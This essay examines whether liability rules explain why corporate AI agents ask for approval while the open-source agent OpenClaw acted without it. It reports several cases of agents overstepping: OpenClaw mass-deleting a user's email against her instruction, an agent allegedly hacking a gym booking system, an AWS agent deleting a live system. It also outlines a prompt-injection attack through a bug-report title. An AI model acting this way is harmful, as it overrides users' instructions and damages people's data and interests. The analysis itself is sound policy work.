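# Do liability rules determine how much autonomy AI agents are given?

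## What the autonomy gap is, and three ways to assign liability

An AI agent is a software system built around one or more AI models that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. An agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or steering each step. Some agents stop for approval before every important step, while others carry on alone. A highly autonomous agent can do damage before anyone has a chance to object, and somebody then bears the loss.

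Told to "organize my inbox", Google's Gemini Agent ranks the to-dos and drafts replies for the user to approve. It asks for confirmation before critical actions such as making purchases or sending messages (Google, *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*) and before deleting an email (Android Central, *Google's Gemini Agent can orchestrate complex tasks on your behalf*). By contrast, OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, shipped in early 2026 with a default setting that ran commands directly on the user's computer without an approval prompt, which its documentation flags as important (OpenClaw, *Exec Tool*). A later page, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, calls this setting "YOLO mode" and lists it as the default.

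In late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched OpenClaw mass-delete her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yet Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions and "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses a long conversation to fit what the model can process at once, and her instruction was lost. The shipped default therefore does not fully explain her loss. She had asked for a check, but only in the chat, where the model processed it like any other text. An approval prompt enforced by ordinary program code would have survived the compaction.

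The autonomy gap is the difference in autonomy between corporate and open-source agents as their makers ship them. One legal explanation is that people who are harmed can sue a company but mostly cannot sue volunteers who give code away "as is".

### OpenClaw and its maker

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a relay between WhatsApp and an AI model. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, a company whose code displays PDF files in other firms' apps, and left in 2023 in a reported €100 million exit. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he built the agent because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*). Its early name, Clawdbot, was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic objected, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw three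 days later.

OpenClaw spread very fast. When the project announced its final name, it reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. By March it had more than 260,000 stars, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Users choose the model behind the agent and talk to it through messaging apps they already have. It runs on their own machines with whatever access they give it, which can include email, calendars, files and the command line.

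For its first three months, OpenClaw was close to a pure volunteer project. Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on it and, by his own account, acting as its legal and security team. That changed in mid-February, when he joined OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move into a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). By July the foundation existed as an American non-profit with paid staff, and OpenAI was among its major donors. OpenClaw announced that Steinberger was still "making the calls" while leading a team inside OpenAI, and the foundation put growth at 4.5 million new agents a week. He was still at OpenAI in October, when he claimed to have used $10 million worth of AI processing in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent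 $10 million in tokens*). The months before the move are therefore the ones to use when comparing a volunteer's choices with a company's, because afterwards Steinberger worked for a company while still directing OpenClaw.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, on scales for undersea robots and later for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these roles to managing an inbox.

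| Level and user's role | How the work divides | Clearing an inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user opens each message and calls for a summary or a draft reply |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The user handles clients' mail while the agent sorts newsletters |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and seeks feedback; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The agent proposes a filing scheme, revises it after comments and applies it |
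| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, hits a failure or reaches an action that requires sign-off | The agent files everything and stops before permanent deletion |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch | The agent files and deletes, and the user reads the log |

Later work has adopted the framework. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, includes only agents at level 2 or above that also pursue complex goals, can change things in their environment and can cope with underspecified instructions.

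Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, would behave at each level of autonomy. At level 3 it submits its plan for comment, while at level 4 it displays the plan and keeps going until it meets an obstacle such as a login screen. The legal explanation of the gap depends on autonomy being a design decision, since a liability rule can only influence autonomy if makers have a choice about it.

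They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which here means the capacity to act at all. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day without harming anyone. OpenClaw combined high autonomy with wide access, and Krebs on Security wrote that it was most useful with "complete access to your digital life".

The two inbox agents are hard to place on the scale. Gemini Agent's confirmations make its user an approver, though the user can also take over at any time, as a collaborator can. OpenClaw with approvals off falls between levels 4 and 5, because nobody has to approve its actions but the user can still send it messages, which a pure observer cannot. The gap between the two agents may therefore be less than one level. Much of it depends on which actions trigger an approval prompt. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent may not reliably recognise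 which actions are consequential. Prompts can also fail when bored users approve everything.

### Who decides how much an agent does

People who argue about whether an agent is "too autonomous" often run together three decisions by different people.

The maker, the company or project that builds and releases the agent, chooses the default permission setting, which applies until someone changes it. The user then grants permissions, for instance by connecting an email account or switching approval prompts on or off. OpenClaw's users could require approvals and confine the agent to an isolated machine, but James Wilson, technology editor of the security show Risky Business, complained in Krebs on Security that far too many simply installed it on their personal devices.

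An organisation that uses an agent in its own business is the deployer, and it makes its own decision about how much autonomy to allow. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a model that businesses can use to operate computers, with an optional safeguard that requires explicit user confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions. Google's consumer agent stops before sending a message, but its business customers can decide whether theirs should. Deployers can also refuse to use an agent at all, or be forced to refuse. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted state agencies and state-run firms from running OpenClaw on office computers.

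The autonomy gap concerns default settings. If many users switch off a corporate agent's prompts, that is evidence of what users want, but it doesn't explain why the company shipped the prompts. A rule that requires makers to pay for harm most directly affects the default. It affects users' and deployers' choices only through what the maker lets them change.

### Strict liability, negligence and disclaimers

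Suppose a designer tells an agent to clear old drafts from a storage drive in a shared office. The agent's delete command includes one folder too many and destroys the archive of a photographer who uses the same drive. She has no contract with the designer or the agent's maker, so she is a third party.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm without proof of carelessness. For some dangerous activities, such as blasting, it is roughly enough to prove that the activity caused the harm. In a product claim, however, the photographer would usually have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect destroyed her files. The rule also generally covers only commercial suppliers. She would probably argue that the missing approval prompt was a design defect. In much of American law, that claim depends on whether a safer design was feasible, and she could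 point to a rival agent that stops before deleting. The maker's good intentions and careful testing would not in themselves be a defence, but the argument over feasible designs makes strict product liability more like negligence than its name suggests.

Under a negligence rule, people pay only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality: omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an approval prompt takes a dollar's worth of users' time per job and prevents a $5,000 loss that would otherwise happen once in a thousand jobs. The prompt saves $5 in expected harm per job for $1, so omitting it is negligent. If the loss would happen only once in ten thousand jobs, the prompt saves just 50 cents,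 and a maker who omits it owes the photographer nothing.

She would also have to prove what happened. Li, an actuary, notes that after incidents with OpenClaw, including Yue's, it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the records are sparse and the same input may not produce the same behaviour twice. This makes a claim harder to prove under either rule, but especially in negligence, where the claimant has to connect the loss to something the maker carelessly did or failed to do.

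A disclaimer is a licence or contract term by which a maker refuses or caps responsibility for harm. It limits the maker's liability under the other two rules, and it binds only people who have accepted it. The photographer did not accept the maker's disclaimer, so it does not block her claim. It may well block the designer's claim, however, so if she sues him and wins, he may be unable to recover the money from the maker, leaving him with the loss. If the agent had destroyed the designer's own files, as it destroyed Yue's email, the disclaimer would have applied in full, subject to whatever limits consumer law sets.

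Whichever rule applies, courts may class the photographer's lost data as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, which they often refuse to compensate.

### Who might pay

The agent itself cannot pay. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, Li writes, and he cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the view that responsibility falls on the people or companies that stand behind an agent as its principal. There are four candidates:

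- the model developer, which trained the underlying AI model;
- the agent maker, which built the software that turns the model's output into actions;
- the deployer, if an organisation put the agent to work;
- the user, who set the task.

One party can fill several of these roles. Google makes both Gemini Agent and the model behind it, so the photographer would have one obvious and wealthy defendant. With OpenClaw, the model might come from Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, the agent from a volunteer project, and the settings from the designer. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A large company therefore often supplies the model even when volunteers make the agent, but to hold that company liable, a claimant would have to show that the model was at fault and not the software around it or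 the permissions the user gave.

Courts have begun to consider whether suppliers, as well as deployers, can be liable. Li recounts that in July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed on the basis that both an employer and Workday, the supplier of its AI screening tool, could be directly liable for hiring decisions. The ruling did not decide who was at fault, and it came under employment law, so it is only a loose guide to liability for deleted files.

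Many volunteer developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay damages, so someone who sues them would recover little. Steinberger probably was not judgment-proof after the sale of his company, so his case doesn't fit well with the view that volunteers release software freely because they have nothing to lose.

It can also be unclear who is a user and who is a third party. Krebs on Security described how, in early 2026, an attacker tampered with Cline, an AI coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without the owners' consent. Those owners had OpenClaw running on their computers, but it would be odd to hold them to its licence.

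### The question as a causal one

Companies face lawsuits and ship agents with approval prompts, while volunteers mostly don't face lawsuits and ship agents without the prompts, but this is only a correlation. The causal question is whether the autonomy gap would shrink if both kinds of maker faced the same liability rules and nothing else changed.

Lawmakers could equalise the rules by exposing open-source makers to the claims that companies face. If liability drives the gap, open-source defaults should then tighten, or some projects should close. Lawmakers could instead give companies the protection that volunteers have, and companies should then begin to remove their agents' prompts. If defaults barely changed in either case, something else would have to explain the gap. Companies and volunteers also differ in other ways, including their customers, their reputations and the technical skill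 of the people who install their software.

Steinberger explained the difference in an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*. He said OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies" because they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong". That could include a lawsuit, but also a security breach, a humiliating headline or the loss of a large customer, which a company would worry about even if nobody could sue it.

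## The argument that liability sets autonomy

The economic reasoning behind the legal explanation comes from work on ordinary accidents. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) separated two ways people can reduce the harm they do. They can take more care, for example by slowing down near a school, or they can lower their activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity they do, for example by driving less. A negligence rule affects only care. Drivers who meet the legal standard owe nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no legal reason to skip an unnecessary trip. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, so each extra mile increases the amount they can expect to pay.

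Shavell set this out in a model. Let x be the injurer's care, y the activity level, l(x) the expected accident loss per unit of activity, and u(x, y) the injurer's own benefit after paying for care. The best outcome for society maximises u(x, y) − y·l(x). Under strict liability the injurer bears all of y·l(x), and so has an incentive to maximise the same expression. Under negligence the injurer no longer bears y·l(x) once x meets the court's standard, and so raises y until one more unit brings no benefit. Where the victims are strangers who can do little to protect themselves, strict liability therefore beats negligence, and negligence beats no liability. The model assumes that courts judge care correctly, that lawsuits cost nothing and that everyone is risk-neutral.

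In this argument, an action an agent takes without approval is like a mile driven. Each one saves the user some trouble but carries a small risk to other people, and even a well-built agent will get some of them wrong. A company that pays for every such error has a reason to let its agent do less alone, while a volunteer who pays for none of them can let the agent take every action that is useful to its user.

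### Whether a permissive default is an activity level or a lack of care

The analogy with driving is loose, because a default permission setting is a design feature and so seems to belong with care rather than activity level. For a seller, Shavell's activity level is the quantity sold, and for goods that customers take away with them, he treats care as an index of the product's safety. But he adds that activity level matters only because courts leave it out of the standard of due care, and that anything else they leave out will cause the same problem. Courts leave it out because they would need too much information to judge it. A judge cannot easily say how many miles a person ought to drive, and would find it just as hard to say how many of an agent's ten thousand actions last month should have gone to a human for approval.

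Courts can more easily judge a single prompt before a single kind of action. Shavell expects them to treat the level of an activity as part of due care whenever they can readily tell what that level should be, and the case behind the Hand formula is close to an example. In January 1944, a tug crew in New York harbour was freeing one barge when a row of six others broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the attendant who lived aboard had been away for 21 hours.

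In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the court had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended. Hand (1947) weighed the burden of keeping someone aboard against the probability and size of the loss. He refused to require an attendant at all times, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". But crews were constantly shifting barges in the crowded harbour, so he held that someone should have been aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

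The precaution in dispute was human oversight, and Hand required it only when the danger was high. A court applying the same reasoning to agents might well require approval before a permanent deletion or a payment, though it would not require approval for every action. Google's Gemini Agent asks for confirmation at about those points. Its designers may have had other reasons, but a company that expected judges to treat some failures to ask as careless would make the same choice.

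### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes a share a of its actions without approval, from a = 0, where it always asks, to a = 1, where it never does. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. The maker earns all the value the agent produces, which is 100a − 50a², so the first unapproved actions add a lot and the last ones almost nothing. The expected harm to third parties is 40a², which grows faster as the agent starts to take riskier actions alone. The maker can halve this harm to 20a² by spending 5 on a safeguard, such as a backup that makes deletions reversible.

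Under strict liability the maker pays for all the harm. With the safeguard, it raises autonomy, a, until a little more would add as much to harm as to value. That happens when 100 − 100a = 40a, so a = 100/140, or 0.71. Harm is then 10.2, and the maker keeps 30.7 after paying for the harm and the safeguard. Without the safeguard it would stop at a = 0.56 and keep 27.8, so the safeguard is worth buying.

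Under negligence, assume that the court considers only the safeguard. At a = 1 the safeguard costs 5 and prevents 20 of harm, so a maker that omits it is negligent under the Hand formula and pays for all the harm. A maker that installs it pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it raises a to 1, where value peaks (100 − 100a = 0). The maker earns 45, third parties suffer 20 of harm, and the net value is 25. The maker could also omit the safeguard without being negligent by keeping a at 0.5 or below, where the safeguard costs at least as much as the harm it would prevent, but it would then earn at most 37.5.

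If a disclaimer holds against everyone, the maker pays for none of the harm. It again chooses a = 1, has no reason to spend 5 on protecting strangers, and keeps 50. Harm is 40 and net value is 10.

| Rule | Share of actions unapproved | Safeguard | Maker's profit | Harm to third parties | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.71 | Yes | 30.7 | 10.2 | 30.7 |
| Negligence | 1 | Yes | 45 | 20 | 25 |
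| Disclaimer that holds against everyone | 1 | No | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out users who would abandon a restricted agent for an open-source one. Negligence and the disclaimer lead to the same level of autonomy here because the court ignores autonomy and the safeguard is cheap and does not get in the user's way. If the safeguard cost 8 instead of 5, the maker would keep more by omitting it and holding a at 0.63, the highest level at which the court would not blame it for that. Where safeguards are cheap, companies under such a negligence rule would build better ones than volunteers do, but their agents would not ask for approval more often.

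This is a problem for the legal explanation, because negligence may well be the rule that AI companies face. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The doctrine of strict liability for dangerous activities probably would not change this. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that courts generally apply it only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell thinks the requirement that an activity be uncommon is a mistake, but while it stands, an agent that millions of people run is unlikely to qualify.

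When the safeguard is cheap, the explanation works under negligence only if courts count autonomy as part of care. In the example they would have good grounds to, because raising a from 0.71 to 1 adds 4.1 to value and 9.8 to harm, which makes the extra autonomy careless by Hand's test. A maker that had to stay at 0.71 to avoid being found negligent would do so, keep 40.9, and produce the same harm and net value as under strict liability.

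The maker doesn't have to be sure that a court would see it this way. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court would treat anything above 0.71 as careless and charge it for all the harm. If it goes above 0.71, the best it can expect is about 40.5, less than the 40.9 it can have safely. A fairly small legal risk can produce the whole effect because a negligent maker pays for all the harm its agent does, while a careful one pays for none of it. I think this is the most persuasive version of the argument, since nobody yet knows what reasonable care for an agent involves.

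### When the maker cannot pay, or earns too little

The example also assumes that the maker has enough money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, such people engage in risky activities too much and take too little care. Insurance does not readily solve this, because 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the injurer would not have to pay without insurance. The problem is milder under negligence, because taking due care removes the liability altogether instead of making it less likely.

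Suppose the harm in the worked example comes as a rare accident, and the maker's assets cover only a quarter of it. Under strict liability, the maker skips the safeguard and raises a to 0.83. Harm rises to 27.8 and net value drops to 20.8, which is worse than under negligence. Under negligence, the same maker still buys the safeguard, because it keeps 45 with the safeguard and at most 41.7 without it. It skips the safeguard only when its assets cover less than about 14% of the loss.

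For a volunteer with no savings, then, a disclaimer may change very little. If lawmakers struck it down, the volunteer would still have almost nothing to lose and might ship the same default. Someone with Steinberger's wealth would have much more reason to care about losing the disclaimer. A company can be judgment-proof too, if its agent could cause damage that the company couldn't pay for.

One remedy is to require money up front. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 conference paper that draws on a safety audit of OpenClaw, proposes strict liability for highly capable agents, along with capital requirements like those for banks. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements may undesirably shut out parties with few assets. Most volunteer projects would be in that group.

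The incentive weakens when victims never sue, or sue and lose, just as it does when the maker can't pay. A maker that expects to pay for one accident in four has the same incentive as one that can afford only a quarter of the damages for each. Agents' sparse records, which the actuary James Li described after the OpenClaw incidents, make this a real possibility. Liability may even make the evidence worse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks.

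Finally, the maker has to earn the value that its agent creates. If it earns only half, strict liability makes it too cautious, because it still pays for all the harm. The maker cuts a to 0.38 and no longer finds the safeguard worth buying. Net value is then 25.1, almost exactly what negligence achieves, and if the maker's share falls any further, negligence does better. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for AI developers partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A volunteer who gives an agent away earns no money from it, so any liability the volunteer really had to pay would be a reason not to release the agent at all, unless fame or enjoyment made up for the liability.

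### When the victim is the user

Yue lost her own email, and the liability rule may matter much less when the loss falls on the product's own user. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that a maker whose product hurts its customers loses sales whether or not anyone sues. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, even though the cars may have had no such fault. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in injuries, they will pay for the guard and the maker will fit it.

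The same holds in the worked example if the harm falls on users who know the risk. They will pay at most the agent's value minus the harm they expect, so the maker chooses a = 0.71 and buys the safeguard even if a disclaimer shields it from all liability.

Strangers have no such influence. Polinsky and Shavell write that a pizza parlour loses customers if its pizzas poison them, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Agents can also harm people other than their users. Axios reported that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user had little reason to complain to the agent's maker, and the person who lost the place was not the maker's customer.

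How well the market protects users depends on what they know. In Shavell's 1980 article, restaurant customers who know only the average risk of food poisoning cannot reward a restaurant that is cleaner than the rest, so no restaurant gains by being cleaner. Someone choosing an agent may likewise know that agents sometimes delete things by mistake, but not which agent does so least often. The maker of a cautious agent then gets complaints about its confirmation prompts and no credit for the accidents they prevent. In that case, liability could improve safety for users as well.

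Polinsky and Shavell expect buyers to be fairly well informed about popular products, because journalists are eager to report their dangers. Journalists reported Yue's accident, yet OpenClaw kept growing fast. Users may have decided the risk was worth taking, or they may have assumed they wouldn't have such an accident. The growth is consistent with both explanations, but only the second would give lawmakers a reason to intervene on users' behalf.

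### People who apply the argument to agents

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, makes the prediction most directly. If the law holds an agent's creator or operator fully liable, "sponsors will maintain tight control to minimize liability exposure, limiting agent potential". Xu, who wants agents to trade and hold money on their own account, sees this as a drawback and proposes moving gradually towards insurance and collateral. Xu gives no evidence that sponsors behave this way.

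Anthropic had barred customers from running OpenClaw on its subscription plans, and Google had banned people who used it to connect to Gmail. In The Bootstrapped Founder's *AI Liability*, a software founder says he believes both companies "don't want to be the first AI provider" responsible for an agent that seriously harms a human. The obvious alternative explanation is cost, since an agent that runs all day can use far more processing than a flat subscription pays for. He dismisses that explanation but cites nothing from inside either company. Liability alone also cannot explain why, by his own account, OpenAI seemed to allow what the other two prohibited, since all three are American companies facing broadly the same law.

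He also suggests how a prompt could protect a company in court. If the user has given consent that can be withdrawn, and the company has a record of it, "any AI action is defensible". *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law for agents, helps explain why. When a model only drafts an email, the causal chain is short, and the user decides what happens to the draft. An agent that acts alone produces a long chain that is hard to reconstruct. An approval prompt puts a user decision back into that chain. A company might therefore add prompts to reduce its liability, even if users click through them and the harm stays the same.

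The European think tank interface compares AI agents to self-driving cars, for which lawmakers have moved responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as the cars have become more autonomous. If courts did the same for agents, a maker that removed approval prompts would owe more in damages, because there would be more harm and the maker would be liable for a larger share of it.

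Others use the argument to call for new law. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* predicts that companies would invest much more in safeguards if they had to pay regardless of fault. It adds that they could not avoid liability by using open-source models, because "whoever deploys the model remains liable". That would give businesses a reason to be careful with open-source agents. But a volunteer who only publishes the code deploys nothing, and could still release it with the prompts turned off.

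## Rival explanations: security, demand and the placing of blame

The autonomy gap might exist even if nobody could sue a company, because makers may set autonomy by what is safe enough, what protects their reputation and what customers want. Alternatively, liability may matter but the causation may run the other way, with makers choosing how much an agent does alone in order to influence who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

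### Hostile text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so anyone who can put words in an email, web page or document that an agent reads can try to give it orders. This attack is called prompt injection. It was the first step in the attack that put OpenClaw on thousands of machines through the coding assistant Cline. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a bug report, which an AI system then read while sorting new reports. Prompt injection is more dangerous when software can act, because, as Microsoft (2026) points out, an injected instruction can then trigger actions rather than just bias a summary.

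Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable defence, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and should at least have supervision such as human approval.

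An inbox agent naturally has all three. A spam email could tell it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The maker can prevent this by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check messages before they go to unfamiliar recipients. The first two measures would make most inbox agents useless. Google's Gemini Agent does roughly the third when it asks before sending. Meta's argument for an approval prompt doesn't mention lawsuits.

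The rule also leads to different levels of autonomy within one company. Meta describes a hypothetical travel assistant that asks a person to confirm every reservation. It also describes an internal coding agent that changes live systems with as little human intervention as possible, because filters keep untrusted text away from it. But liability could produce the same difference, since a coding agent that breaks its owner's systems may harm nobody who would sue.

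Prompt injection cannot explain the autonomy gap by itself, because open-source agents face it too. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found similar capabilities and the same underlying risks. ChatGPT Agent typically asked before sensitive actions such as sending email, and it blocked bank transfers, while OpenClaw did not enforce any approval. In *State of the Claw*, a talk about the project, Steinberger likewise argued that the risk is inherent in powerful agents, not specific to his. If two makers face the same danger and respond differently, the difference must come from what they stand to lose, who uses their agents or how the agents work.

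### One trusted user

OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, and its developers defend this in their security documentation. They assume the agent is a personal assistant with one trusted operator, the person who installs and controls it. For that person, they write, the default is "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The agent runs on the operator's own machine with the operator's own accounts, so in principle it can do only what the operator could already do. On this reasoning, an approval prompt only asks operators to confirm an instruction they have just given.

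The developers are stricter about who can give the agent orders. By default, a stranger who messages it receives a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The program that controls the agent accepts connections only from the same machine and requires authentication. Developers who felt free to ignore harm because nobody could sue them would probably not have added these protections. But the protections mainly benefit the owner. They don't help a stranger whom the agent harms while carrying out its owner's wishes, and according to the liability explanation, strangers are the people developers will neglect.

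The argument from a trusted user is also incomplete, as the developers acknowledge, because an agent with a trusted owner can still read untrusted content. They write that prompt injection "is not solved" and that it can arrive through a web page, an email or an attachment even if only the owner can message the agent. They list approvals and sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, among the measures that enforce real limits. They also publish a stricter configuration that stops the agent from running commands at all, but all of these measures are optional. The default therefore reflects a judgement that convenience is worth the risk, which makes it better evidence for the demand explanation than for the security one.

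Where an agent runs also affects who has to secure it. A company that hosts an agent for millions of people may hold access to all their accounts, so one flaw could expose them all. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for business customers, makes the operator of a hosted platform responsible for protecting any credentials it stores. When the agent runs on a customer's own computers, the customer controls the environment. OpenClaw advertises this arrangement on its home page with the words "Runs on your machine" and "Nobody's business model".

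Yet OpenClaw's design makes its default possible without requiring it. Companies make local agents too, and Microsoft's are not permissive. Only an administrator can switch on the agent features in Windows, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's stated principles also have users approve an agent's actions, although PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* describes the principles as aspirations and not guarantees.

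### Hobbyists and business customers

OpenClaw began as a weekend project in which security was not a priority, as Steinberger acknowledges in Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*. Its early users wanted an agent without the usual restrictions. Ben Seri of Zafran Security says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), "The only rule is that it has no rules." Some users knew how to limit the risk. In *Clankers with claws*, the programmer Hansson (2026) describes setting up his agent on a virtual machine, isolated from his personal data and logins.

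Differences between users can produce an autonomy gap even without liability. In the worked example, an agent that takes a share a of its actions without approval creates value of 100a − 50a². Suppose that all the harm now falls on the user, who understands the risk, and that it equals h × a², where h is larger for users with more to lose. The user does best when a = 50/(50 + h). For a hobbyist with an isolated machine, h might be 5, which gives a = 0.91. For a business whose agent can reach customer records, h might be 75, which gives a = 0.40. Makers that serve hobbyists would then ship very different defaults from makers that serve businesses, even under the same law.

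Steinberger's plans when he joined OpenAI are consistent with this. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He attributed the extra caution to the new audience. But he was also moving to a company with much more to lose, so his move can't show whether the audience or the company's greater exposure influenced him more.

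Self-selection among users explains the permissive default less well as the audience grows. Trend Micro called OpenClaw "surprisingly easy to use" and cited a report that one in five organisations had deployed it without their IT department's approval. Those deployments do not look much like careful experiments on an isolated machine, yet OpenClaw's later documentation still listed the permissive default.

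Companies also sell control as a feature. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described how Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were rushing to release agents that businesses would find more acceptable than OpenClaw. Nvidia's NemoClaw is a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure. OpenAI advises security chiefs to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It also warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives, so a company has commercial reasons to limit approval prompts as well as to add them.

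Buyers are not uniformly cautious either. Goldman reported that 77% of the 1,200 security professionals surveyed by the software company Ivanti were at least somewhat comfortable with AI systems acting without human oversight.

Agents can harm the companies that run them even when no court is involved. Axios reported that an agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and recreated a live system after a person set its permissions wrongly, causing a 13-hour outage. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed the advice gave colleagues access to sensitive company and customer information. A large company also has more reputation at stake than a new volunteer project with no other products, because people who stop trusting the company's agent may also stop trusting its email or cloud service.

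Demand and liability are hard to separate. Brooke Johnson, Ivanti's chief legal officer, told Axios that companies will be responsible for their agents' actions as they are for their employees'. A business that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes will want approval prompts and good records, and the maker will see this as customer demand. Liability can therefore affect an agent's default autonomy through the deployer, even if nobody can sue the maker.

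### Approval prompts as a way to place blame

An approval prompt can protect the maker even if it prevents no accidents, because the user has then authorised the act. According to the blame-placing explanation, makers therefore choose their prompts, warnings and records with a future dispute in mind.

This could put the user in the position described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), that of a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology.

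One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots monitor computers more than they fly. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

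Elish attributes this partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

An approval prompt is a similar kind of handover. If the agent asked, it worked as designed, and the result looks like the choice of the person who clicked, who may have known very little. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, another of Elish's cases, operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and they shut off pumps that the plant needed. A user who approves a delete command without seeing which files it covers is not much better informed. Even a user who understands every step may not foresee their combined result. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail, people ask the wrong question about why*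 describes a hypothetical record of forty-seven approvals that gives no hint of the outcome.

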